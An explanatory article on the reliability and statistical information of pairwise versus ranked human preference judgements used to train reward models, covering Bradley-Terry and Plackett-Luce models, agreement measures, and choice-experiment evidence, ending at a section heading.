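# Pairwise and k-wise comparisons in collecting human preference data: reliability and cost

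## Pairwise and k-wise judgements, and what reliability means

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two items and decides which is better. In a k-wise comparison, the person sees K items together, with K larger than two, and normally ranks them all from best to worst. Psychologists have used both formats for more than a century, on lifted weights, handwriting and opinions. AI developers now use them to find out which chatbot answers people prefer. A ranking yields more comparisons per screen than a pair does, but it takes longer, and people may judge less consistently when they see many items at once.

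Developers collect these data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds the practical reason that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Developers use the judgements to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to read a prompt and a response and output a single number, the score. Training pushes the score of the response people preferred above that of the one they rejected. A further round of training then uses the reward model in place of people to steer the chatbot towards responses with high scores, so mistakes in the human judgements can end up in the chatbot's behaviour.

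Suppose a user asks a language model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the model writes four responses. Response A is correct and easy to follow, B is correct but long, C is vague, and D gives the wrong explanation that the sky reflects the sea. An annotator, the person who supplies the judgements, could compare the responses in pairs, which takes six screens: A with B, A with C, A with D, B with C, B with D, and C with D. Or the annotator could see all four on one screen and rank them from best to worst as A, B, C, D. This ranking implies a judgement on each of the six pairs.

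These six results are the implied pairs of the ranking. A full ranking of K items has K(K−1)/2 implied pairs, which is 6 for four items, 36 for nine and 190 for twenty. Because they all come from one act of judgement, they provide less information than the same number of independent answers. According to Lambert, the annotators for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine responses per prompt.

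### From judgements to scores

Neither format produces scores directly. The usual bridge for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a score s and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their scores. If w(A) stands for e raised to the power s(A), then

P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

If the four responses A, B, C and D have invented scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, their weights w are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39), or 0.73, and the chance that they prefer A to D is 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

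The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For the order A, B, C, D this gives

P(A, B, C, D) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(C) / (w(C) + w(D)).

With the same scores, the three fractions are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, and their product is 0.31. The other 23 possible orders share the remaining 0.69 of the probability. With only two items, there is a single fraction, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

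Under Plackett-Luce, the chance that an annotator places A anywhere above B in the ranking of four is still 0.73, exactly as if the annotator had seen only A and B. This is mathematically convenient, but fitting both kinds of data with one set of scores requires the strong assumption that annotators discriminate between A and B equally well with or without C and D on the screen. If the extra options make annotators more careless, the loss can be represented by multiplying all the scores by a scale parameter below 1. At 0.5, the chance of putting A over B falls from 0.73 to 0.62.

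### Thurstone and the origin of the method

The idea of a hidden score with judgements scattered around it goes back to Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that the same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an item makes on a person fluctuates, and he defined a scale on which the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The law reads

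S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of two items on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their fluctuations, r is the correlation between those fluctuations, and x₁₂ is the normal deviate (the distance from the mean in standard deviations) that corresponds to the proportion of judgements in favour of item 1. Thurstone had two opposite effects in mind for r. A generous mood lifts both items at once, while contrast makes one item look worse because the other looks good. His simplest version, Case V, sets r to zero and makes all the spreads equal, so that the distance is just 1.41 times x₁₂. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Once the units match, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point.

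Paired comparison was laborious, however. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), Thurstone noted that twenty items need 190 judgements, and he proposed rank order as a substitute. In his example, a subject who ranks four items in the order B, D, A, C supplies six pairwise judgements. Tallying these for hundreds of people was also laborious, so he derived a shortcut. To estimate the share of people who place b above a, he multiplied, for each rank, the share who put a at that rank by the share who put b higher, and added up the products. He split the cases where both would fall on the same rank evenly between the two. He tested the method on rankings of twenty handwriting specimens by 370 people, which Hevner had collected. On average the estimates were off by 0.0078.

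Thurstone got that figure by comparing his formula with a full tally of the same rankings, so the close match supports his way of counting but doesn't show whether people who rank and people who judge pairs give the same answers. For that, he relied on Hevner's comparison of the two methods, whose results he described as practically identical. But those results were proportions over a large group, which could agree closely even if individuals were much more erratic in one format than in the other.

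### Agreement with oneself and with others

Researchers use "reliability" for at least four properties of such judgements, and a format may do well on one and badly on another. Thurstone's 1927 paper separated two of them. In his Case I, one observer judges each pair many times; in Case II, many observers judge each pair once. He treated extending the first case to the second as an assumption that was safe as long as prejudices for or against some feature did not split the group. Such a split is easy to imagine with chatbot responses. If half the annotators like long explanations and half like short ones, each may give the same answer every time while the group disagrees about B and C.

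Test-retest agreement is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured it in a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% where they had originally called one response "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable to use for testing their models, so they tested only on the clear ones.

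With only ten people and 75 pairs, the margin of error around 68% would be about ten points either way even if the 75 judgements were independent, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. The gap is in the direction the Bradley-Terry model would predict, though. If p is the probability that someone picks their usual favourite, the probability of the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)². With the scores above, that is 0.61 for A against B and 0.91 for A against D. A test-retest figure therefore depends on how close the items are as well as on how careful the person is, so two formats can only be compared fairly on the same items. An agreement of 68% corresponds to a p of 0.8 if we assume that all pairs are equally hard, that the scale allows no ties, and that nobody remembers their first answer.

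Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same answer. The raw percentage can flatter, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. Both choose the left response 40 times and both choose the right response 30 times, so they agree on 70% of the pairs. One annotator chooses left 50 times in total and the other 60 times. If they answered independently at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50 of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

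Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use stored preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the expected agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem if the interface shuffles left and right, because each side then wins about half the time. Expected agreement is then close to 0.5, so kappa is roughly 2 × observed agreement − 1.

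The common measure for rankings is Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of items that two rankings place in the same order, subtracts the pairs they place in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. If one annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, they disagree on A–B and C–D and agree on the other four pairs, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Like kappa on shuffled pairs, tau equals twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus 1. The two measures therefore share a scale, which helps in comparing pairwise judgements with rankings. With four items, tau can take only seven values, so one screen gives little information about agreement and researchers have to average over many. Tau also gives a swap of the two best responses the same weight as a swap of the two worst.

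Annotators can be consistent in their own judgements and still disagree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373. (Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, and it works with several annotators who each rate only some of the items.) Yet when annotators rated a pair again much later, in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because being within one point on a five-point scale is a lenient test. The annotators were also rating similarity rather than preference.

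Pooling many people's answers can also yield a high reliability figure from noisy judgements. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated the preferences separately in each. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not. These figures measure the reliability of averages, and individual errors largely cancel in a big enough pool, so a format could score well whether it elicits careful or careless judgements.

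### Circular preferences

Internal consistency means that one person's answers fit together. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three answers. In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith built a test on the number of these circular triads. Iida, who adapted the test to a technique for business decisions, mentions its continued use in sensory testing. Someone who answers at random produces a circular triad in a quarter of all triples on average.

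The number of circular triads is an odd measure of error, because a single mistake can produce two, one or none. Suppose an annotator's real order is A, B, C, D, and one of the six answers is wrong. A mistake between A and D produces two circular triads, A–B–D and A–C–D. A mistake between A and C produces one. A mistake between neighbours such as A and B produces none, because the answers then fit the consistent order B, A, C, D. Neighbours are the hardest to tell apart, so the most common mistakes go undetected. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith counted triads only for simplicity and convenience. He proposed instead counting the fewest answers that would have to be reversed to remove every circular triad. This measure is 1 for the mistake between A and D, but still 0 for the mistake between A and B.

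A single full ranking cannot contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. An annotator who ranks four items A, B, C, D has placed A above C, regardless of which they would have chosen if shown only those two. An annotator whose preferences seem to form a cycle has to break it somewhere to produce a ranking, and the ranking doesn't record where. The absence of cycles in ranking data is therefore no evidence that rankings are more reliable than pairwise judgements.

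Comparing how often pairwise answers and rankings contain cycles can be misleading, as the four responses show. Six pairwise answers can come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of these correspond to an order. If an annotator judges the six pairs independently, following the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the answers will contain at least one cycle about 28% of the time (own calculation). If the same annotator ranks the four responses following the Plackett-Luce model with the same scores, there will never be a cycle. Yet the chance of putting A above B is 0.73 in both cases, and the chances for every other pair are also the same under both methods, so the annotator is no more accurate when ranking.

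Pairwise data can reveal inconsistent choices, which is partly why Peterson and Brown (1998) valued the method in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*. Their data, on choices among goods and sums of money, supported transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This may not carry over to chatbot responses, which differ in accuracy, length and tone at the same time. Lambert warns that measured preferences may stop being transitive as the setting becomes more complex. An annotator might choose A over B for brevity, B over C for content, and C over A for tone. Such a cycle would reflect the person's preferences rather than a lapse of attention.

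A fair comparison of the formats needs a measure that can detect unreliability in both. One such measure is test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's answers match when they judge the same items a second time, since both rankings and pairwise answers can change between sittings. *An enquiry into the method of paired comparison* (Brown and Peterson, 2009) assessed test-retest reliability separately from the consistency of choices, using data from five studies.

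### Recovering a known order

The most direct test is whether the judgements recover an order that the experimenter already knows. More than a decade before Thurstone's law, Barrett's *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons* applied both formats to three sets of material. People judged weights for heaviness, handwriting for excellence, and propositions for how firmly they believed them. Only the weights have a correct order, which a balance can establish.

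Chatbot responses are mostly like the handwriting. D is wrong about the sea, so an annotator who ranks it first has made a mistake. But sensible people could disagree about whether the long but correct B should rank above the short, vague C, and no physical measurement can settle the question. Thurstone regarded this independence from physical measurement as the main characteristic of his law. He later called the law's unit frankly subjective in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that it still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

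Such checks are weaker than comparing answers with a known order. An annotator who always picks the longer response would repeat every answer at a retest and never give circular preferences. Several annotators with the same habit would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1 on pairs and a tau of 1 on rankings, yet all would rank the long-winded B above the clearer A.

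## How much a ranking of k items tells compared with separate pairs

The pairs implied by a ranking are worth less than the same number of separate judgements, partly because a ranking has fewer possible answers. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking can carry at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, where a bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. Judging the six pairs separately can yield up to 6 bits. With nine responses, the limit is 18.5 bits for the ranking and 36 for the separate pairs.

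These limits depend only on how many different answers each format allows. An annotator who orders four responses at random produces the full 4.6 bits but gives no information about their quality. The value of the judgements for training a reward model depends on how precisely the scores can be estimated from them, which depends on how the errors within one ranking are related.

### One impression per response

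A second way to state the Plackett-Luce model shows how the errors are related. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes an annotator who forms one impression of each item, equal to its score plus a random error, and then ranks the items by these impressions. This is Thurstone's idea, except that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

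An annotator who ranks several responses uses one impression of each response in all its comparisons. If they rank responses A, B, C and D and overlook how vague C is, the mistake helps C in all three of its comparisons. If they judged the six pairs separately, they would read C three times, and their errors would partly cancel out.

If three responses A, B and C are equally good, A beats both B and C in separate comparisons a quarter of the time. In a ranking, A is above both whenever it comes first, which happens a third of the time. So once an annotator has ranked A above B, the chance that A is also above C is 2/3, rather than the 1/2 it would be in a separate comparison. Some of the pairs implied by a ranking add no information because they follow from the others.

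### The value of a ranking in separate pairs

Fisher information is the standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number. It is high if a small change in that number would noticeably change the probabilities of the possible answers. With plenty of data, the variance of the best estimate is 1 divided by the information.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one pairwise comparison provides p(1 − p) units of information about the difference between the two items' scores, where p is the chance of preferring the first item. The maximum is 0.25, when the items are equally good. A hundred comparisons of two equal responses provide 25 units, so the estimated difference has a variance of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.2. For A against D in the earlier example, where p is 0.95, one comparison provides only 0.045 units because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

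The same rule gives the value of a ranking (own calculation). Suppose that K responses are equally good. The annotator first picks the best, and each response has a chance of 1/K. The information about any one score is (1/K)(1 − 1/K), which adds up to 1 − 1/K over all K responses. The next pick, from K − 1 responses, adds 1 − 1/(K − 1), and so on until the choice between the last two adds 1/2. The total is

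(1 − 1/2) + (1 − 1/3) + ... + (1 − 1/K) = K − H_K, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K.

By the same measure, a separate pairwise comparison provides 1/2, so a full ranking provides as much information as 2(K − H_K) independent comparisons spread evenly over the possible pairs. For four responses, the three picks provide 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92, which is equivalent to 3.8 separate comparisons. A ranking of three responses is equivalent to 2.3 comparisons and implies 3 pairs, a ranking of seven is equivalent to 8.8 and implies 21, and a ranking of nine is equivalent to 12.3 and implies 36. The information grows roughly in proportion to K, while the number of implied pairs grows with the square of K. Adding a ninth response to a ranking of eight creates eight more implied pairs but adds only as much information as 1.8 separate comparisons.

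When the responses differ in quality, a ranking provides a larger share of the information that separate pairs would. With the scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, a ranking of A, B, C and D provides about 76% of the information in six separate judgements, compared with 64% when all four are equally good (own calculation). Obvious comparisons such as A against D provide little information in either format, so less is lost by inferring them from the ranking. Both formats provide less information than they do when the responses are equally good, and the ranking's total falls by about a third.

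Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, derived the same quantity in a different way. They considered many people who each rank K items from a large collection, and found a lower limit on the squared error of any unbiased estimate of the scores. For a fixed total number of items shown, this limit is proportional to 1 / (1 − H_K/K), which is 4 for pairs, 2.1 for rankings of four and 1.5 for rankings of nine, and approaches 1 for very long rankings.

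That final value of 1 matches a limit they derived by assuming that people's raw impressions could be observed as numbers, errors included. Even direct access to those numbers could therefore cut the squared error only to a quarter of what pairs achieve, and rankings of four already nearly halve it. If a project moves from pairs to rankings of nine but shows people the same total number of responses, it gets eight times as many pairwise results, but the squared error should fall only by a factor of about 2.7.

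Hajek and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,024 items. They cut long rankings into shorter ones, from 512 items down to 2, keeping the total number of items shown the same. With plenty of data, the squared error was about four times as high with pairs as with the full rankings when all items were equally good, and about six times as high when quality varied so much that the best item would beat the worst 98% of the time. The simulated people followed the Plackett-Luce model perfectly however long the list was, which no real annotator could do with hundreds of items.

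In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), an algorithm learned reward functions for two control tasks, driving and the game Lunar Lander, from answers to 25 questions. It learned as well when each answer ranked three options as when each answer gave the preferred option out of five.

### Full likelihood or splitting

Two common methods turn rankings into scores. The full-likelihood method finds the scores that make the observed rankings most probable under the Plackett-Luce model. Splitting breaks every ranking into its implied pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model as if each pair were a separate judgement. OpenAI used splitting for InstructGPT, according to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023).

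Zhu and colleagues proved that splitting rankings into pairs and fitting whole rankings both converge on the true scores as the number of rankings grows, provided that people rank as the Plackett-Luce model assumes. This works for pairs because each implied pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores. Splitting treats overlapping judgements as independent and, according to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on robot learning, "discards the joint structure of the ranking". The overlap affects how much the estimates vary from sample to sample, but it doesn't bias them.

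Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, give a more concrete explanation. Splitting chooses the scores for which every item's expected rank equals the average rank it received. If annotators put A first half of the time and second the other half, its average rank is 1.5, and the method adjusts the scores until A's expected rank under the model is also 1.5. Averages like this are correct in the long run even if the judgements behind them overlap. Han and Xu proved that both methods converge even when the number of items grows with the data, as long as the rankings stay below some fixed length and link the items together well enough. With either method, if no chain of comparisons connects two groups of responses, the data can't show which group is better.

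Splitting a ranking into pairs loses some information, though, because it uses only the average ranks. The loss can be calculated for responses of equal quality (own calculation). In a random order, a response's rank has a variance of (K² − 1)/12, and raising its score by a small amount improves its expected rank by (K − 1)/4 times that amount. Squaring the factor (K − 1)/4 and dividing by the variance gives the information about one score. Summing this over all K responses and doubling it, as before, shows that a split ranking is worth 3K(K − 1) / (2(K + 1)) separate pairs. Zhu and colleagues' general variance formula for splitting gives the same result.

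| Responses ranked | Implied pairs | Worth in separate pairs, full likelihood | Worth in separate pairs, splitting | Share kept by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 94% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 89% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 88% |

A developer who splits 100 rankings of nine items into pairs therefore learns about as much as they would by applying the full likelihood to 88 such rankings. This share falls towards 75% for very long rankings. At the sizes used for chatbot responses, the loss is modest and much smaller than the gap between either column and the number of implied pairs.

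The error bounds that Zhu and colleagues proved seem to favour splitting. They assumed that a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features and bounded the error in the estimated weights, counting errors more heavily where the data contain more contrast. Without a small correction term, the bounds after n rankings are

full likelihood: C √(K⁴(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

splitting: C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

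Here C is a constant, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and γ is a number that shrinks as the possible scores become more extreme. Both bounds fall in proportion to 1/√n, so collecting four times as many rankings halves them. The first bound is larger by a factor of K², which is 16 for four responses and 81 for nine, and its γ is also smaller.

This upper bound on the error is almost certainly far too pessimistic. Zhu and colleagues said its dependence on K was probably loose and attributed this to their method of proof. With a large number of rankings, no well-behaved method can have a lower variance than the full likelihood, so the full likelihood must be the more accurate of the two, although the bounds suggest the opposite. In the equal-quality case, the variance falls by a factor of 12 from pairs to rankings of nine, while K⁴ rises from 16 to 6,561.

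Their simulation supports this. They drew features and weights at random in three dimensions, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine items, and applied both methods. The error of each method shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine items than with four, as in the table. Because the rankings came from the Plackett-Luce model, the simulation tests the mathematics but provides no evidence about human annotators.

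The full likelihood gets its advantage over splitting by weighting the places in a ranking unequally. If fitting starts with equal scores for four responses, splitting pushes the scores of the first, second, third and fourth by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, in equal steps. The full likelihood pushes them by 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so the step from third to last is three times the step from first to second (own calculation). The steps differ because the Gumbel distribution has a long upper tail. A mediocre response can come first through a lucky impression, but a good one rarely makes a bad enough impression to come last. If annotators are careless about the bottom of the list, the full likelihood gives the most weight to the places they ranked least carefully, and its advantage could disappear.

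A more practical danger of splitting rankings is that software may treat the six pairs implied by a ranking of four as independent judgements and report standard errors that are too small. If the responses are equally good, the true standard errors are 1.29 times as large as those reported for rankings of four, and 1.83 times as large for rankings of nine. A nominal 95% confidence interval would then contain the true value about 87% of the time for rankings of four and 72% for rankings of nine (own calculation). Resampling whole rankings rather than single pairs avoids the problem.

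Splitting rankings into pairs also gives long rankings too much weight in a dataset with rankings of different lengths. A ranking of nine items produces six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, but only three times the information after splitting. Hajek and colleagues compensated by dividing the weight of each implied pair by K − 1, where K is the number of items ranked. This reduces the total weight of the nine-item ranking from 6 times that of the four-item ranking to 2.25 times.

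### Leaving out some of the pairs

Keeping only the neighbouring pairs from a ranking biases the scores, even though the other pairs follow from them. For the order A, B, C, D, this means keeping A over B, B over C and C over D, and dropping the other three pairs. Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, so that A should beat C 88% of the time. If we keep only neighbours, we compare A with C only when B isn't between them. This excludes the order A, B, C, which is the most common one and has A above C. In the remaining cases, A is above C only 81% of the time (own calculation). More data won't remove the bias, because it comes from how the pairs are selected.

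Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out which selections of pairs avoid this bias. As Khetan and Oh explain the rule, each place in the ranking must be compared either with every lower place or with none. The rule allows keeping all the implied pairs, or only those that compare the winner with each item below it, but it doesn't allow keeping only the pairs of adjacent items.

Khetan and Oh also warn that naively splitting incomplete orders into pairs can give estimates that remain wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose annotators tell us only which of six responses they would put in third place, and which ones are above and below it. Naive splitting would use every pair that follows, including those between the two responses above and the three below. A sound method would use only the comparisons of the third response with the three below it. With a full ranking, using all the implied pairs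 is sound, so the warning doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues.

The rule allows different weights for different places. Azari Soufiani and colleagues had proposed equal weights, and Khetan and Oh looked for the weights that give the most accurate estimates. For equally good responses, splitting a ranking into pairs is as efficient as using the full likelihood if each pair is weighted by 1 divided by the number of responses left when its winner is picked (own calculation). In a ranking of four, the winner's three pairs get a weight of 1/4 each, the runner-up's two remaining pairs 1/3 each, and the last pair 1/2, so pairs lower in the ranking again get more weight.

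Another option is to select pairs that share no response. For a ranking of four, a developer could decide in advance to use only A against B and C against D. Under the Plackett-Luce model these two results are independent, so ordinary pairwise software reports correct standard errors. However, this keeps only two pairs from a ranking that carries as much information as 3.8 separate pairs. Hajek and colleagues showed that the method still needs at most a modest multiple of the minimum amount of data. For a collection of n items, the total number of items shown has to grow with n log n, while every method needs it to grow at least in proportion to n.

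There is little computational reason to split full rankings into pairs, because their probability under the Plackett-Luce model is a simple product. But if annotators report only which response is in tenth place, computing the likelihood requires summing over all 362,880 possible orders of the nine above it. Exact standard errors can require a lot of computation even for full rankings. Han and Xu avoided the full likelihood in an analysis of horse races with up to 14 runners because the computation for its variance formula grows with the factorial of the number of runners, which is about 87 billion for 14.

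### How far the figures depend on the model

All these values assume that an annotator's errors are independent from one response to the next, and that they are no larger when many responses are on screen than when there are two. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) relies on the first assumption in an extreme way. It proves that k-wise comparisons can cut the number of questions to human evaluators by a factor roughly proportional to k. The method treats pairs that share no item as independent, so it would show an evaluator several copies of A and several copies of B at once and count each pairing of a copy of A with a copy of B as a new judgement.

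But a real person who sees three copies of A and three copies of B will recognise them and express one opinion three times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the gain "might be an artifact of the PL model".

The warning applies most strongly to duplicates, but a milder form of the problem affects four different responses. An annotator who forgets that the explanation of the blue sky is for a ten-year-old will misjudge all four in related ways, perhaps by favouring technical detail. Personal taste has a similar effect, because a ranking records one person's taste on one occasion, while four separate pairs could go to four people whose tastes partly average out. The value of 3.8 pairs is therefore too high when annotators differ in what they want, unless the same person would also have judged the separate pairs.

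The shape of the error curve has less effect on the total. If the errors follow the normal distribution of Thurstone's Case V, a ranking of four equally good responses is worth 3.6 pairs instead of 3.8, and a ranking of nine is worth 10.9 instead of 12.3 (own calculation). But last place no longer carries extra weight, because first and last place move the scores by the same amount in opposite directions. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) extends the theory to a wider family of error curves and aims to quantify the difference between full rankings and answers that name only the winner.

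The assumption that annotators rank items as carefully as they compare pairs matters much more. Zhu and colleagues considered only small sets, reasoning that people have trouble comparing many items at once. If this trouble multiplies all the scores by a scale parameter c, the information is multiplied by c². If c is 0.5, a ranking of four gives as much information as 0.25 × 3.83 = 0.96 pairs, so an annotator who orders four responses provides slightly less information than one who carefully compares two (own calculation).

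The ranking can lose its advantage well before that point. Four responses could instead make two separate pairs, so for the same number of responses shown, ranking is better only if c stays above 0.72. For nine responses, which would make four and a half pairs, the threshold is 0.60. For A and B, whose scores differ by 1, rankings of four lose this advantage if the chance of preferring A drops from 73% to 67%, and rankings of nine lose it if the chance drops to 65%.

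## How consistency changes with the number of items shown

Nobody seems to have compared how consistently people judge the same language-model responses when shown sets of different sizes. The best evidence on set size comes from surveys in which people chose among yogurts, journeys or plans for restoring a wetland. Recent figures for chatbot responses and paintings cover only pairs.

The test-retest agreement of 68.0% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* might be too high for ordinary pairs, because a language model had first picked the 15 pairs with the most substantial differences from each participant's 100. It might also be too low, because participants could answer "about the same", and anyone who moved from a preference to a tie on the second occasion counted as inconsistent. Participants called ties in 18% of the judgements that the researchers kept. Someone who answered at random and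 called ties at that rate would repeat a preference only 41% of the time, compared with 50% if ties were not allowed (own calculation).

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert compared 612 pairs of paintings on each of five qualities, such as composition, and also gave every painting marks from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 when rankings have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical. It averaged 0.795 for the pairs and 0.697 for the marks. With five experts, this means the average rank correlation between two experts was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.62 for marks (own calculation).

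The higher figure measures agreement between the experts' rankings, not between single judgements. The researchers built each expert's ranking for each quality from about 24 comparisons per painting, so many slips cancelled out. The marks were also at a disadvantage, because a five-point scale leaves many of the 50 paintings in a category tied. Zhao and colleagues report that pairs still did better when they equalised the number of judgements. They also cite a finding by Song and colleagues that annotators of machine translations agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time. Showing two items instead of one therefore seems to make people more consistent, and there is no obvious reason why the benefit should stop at two.

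### Why raw agreement figures can mislead

An annotator who ranks four responses will seem less consistent than one who judges pairs, even if both are equally careful. Suppose that A, B, C and D have the invented scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, and that an annotator who follows the Plackett-Luce model ranks them twice. The two rankings will be identical only 16% of the time, because all six implied pairs have to match at once. Checked one by one, 72% of the pairs will match, which is the same rate that separate pairwise judgements would give (own calculation).

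Counting how often people pick the best item has a similar problem. The annotator prefers A to B 73% of the time when those are the only two responses, but picks A as the best of all four only 64% of the time. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time with two responses and 25% with four.

Neighbours in a ranking, meaning responses ranked next to each other, are also closer in quality when the set is larger. If response quality follows a bell curve, the average gap between neighbours is 61% of the average gap between two randomly drawn responses in a set of four, and 33% in a set of nine (own calculation). Annotators will therefore swap neighbours more often in a large set, even if they are just as careful. The average gap across all the pairs implied by the ranking is the same at any set size, so agreement on all pairs is a fairer measure of consistency than agreement on neighbours.

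Economists who study choices usually get round these problems by estimating a scale parameter c, which multiplies all the scores, and letting it differ between set sizes. The variance of people's errors is proportional to 1/c², so halving c quadruples the variance. Researchers can't estimate both the scores and the scale from the choices alone, because doubling all the scores and halving c leaves every probability unchanged. They therefore set c to 1 for one set size and assume that the scores are the same for every set size. If every gap between scores then looks 20% smaller in sets of five, c is 0.8 for those sets.

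A scale of 0.8 would reduce the chance of preferring A to B from 73% to 69%. The chance of giving the same answer twice would fall only from 61% to 57%, so a small retest could easily miss the change. A ranking of four loses its advantage over separate pairs when the scale drops to 0.72. Researchers would need about 1,700 repeated judgements in each format, on pairs like A and B, to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level (own calculation). The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 75 repeated judgements in one format.

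### What choice experiments found

In a choice experiment, survey respondents repeatedly choose one of several options, each described by a few features such as price. Researchers estimate from these choices how much weight people give to each feature. Some researchers have varied the number of options per question to see whether the choices become noisier.

In at least one such study, consistency rose and then fell as the number of options grew. *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) found a quadratic relationship between the number of options and the variance of people's errors, with the variance first decreasing and then increasing, according to *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions* (Weng, Morrison and colleagues, 2017). Weng and colleagues suggest that the variance may decrease at first because a larger set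 is more likely to include an option that suits the person well. Past some point, the difficulty of weighing up so many options outweighs this benefit.

Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, also found that showing more options could be better up to a point. They varied the number of questions per survey and the number of options per question, and modelled the scale parameter as a function of both. The best combination was six questions with five options each. Because the two numbers were optimized together, five options may not be best for an annotator who has hundreds of screens to complete.

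Other researchers varied several parts of the survey at once. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, studied choices in Chile involving travel times and costs. They changed the number of options, the number of features, the number of values each feature could take, the range of those values and the number of questions, and all five affected the variance of the choices. Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, looked for the same effects in the UK and found less cause for concern. Some of their more complex surveys even produced a higher scale parameter, meaning more consistent answers, and they concluded that people could cope with a large number of options.

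Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, again found that all of these survey features affected the error variance. They also found that people were more likely to abandon surveys with five options per question. Those who give up are probably less patient than those who finish, so large sets may look more reliable than they would if everyone completed the survey.

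#### Two to six yogurts

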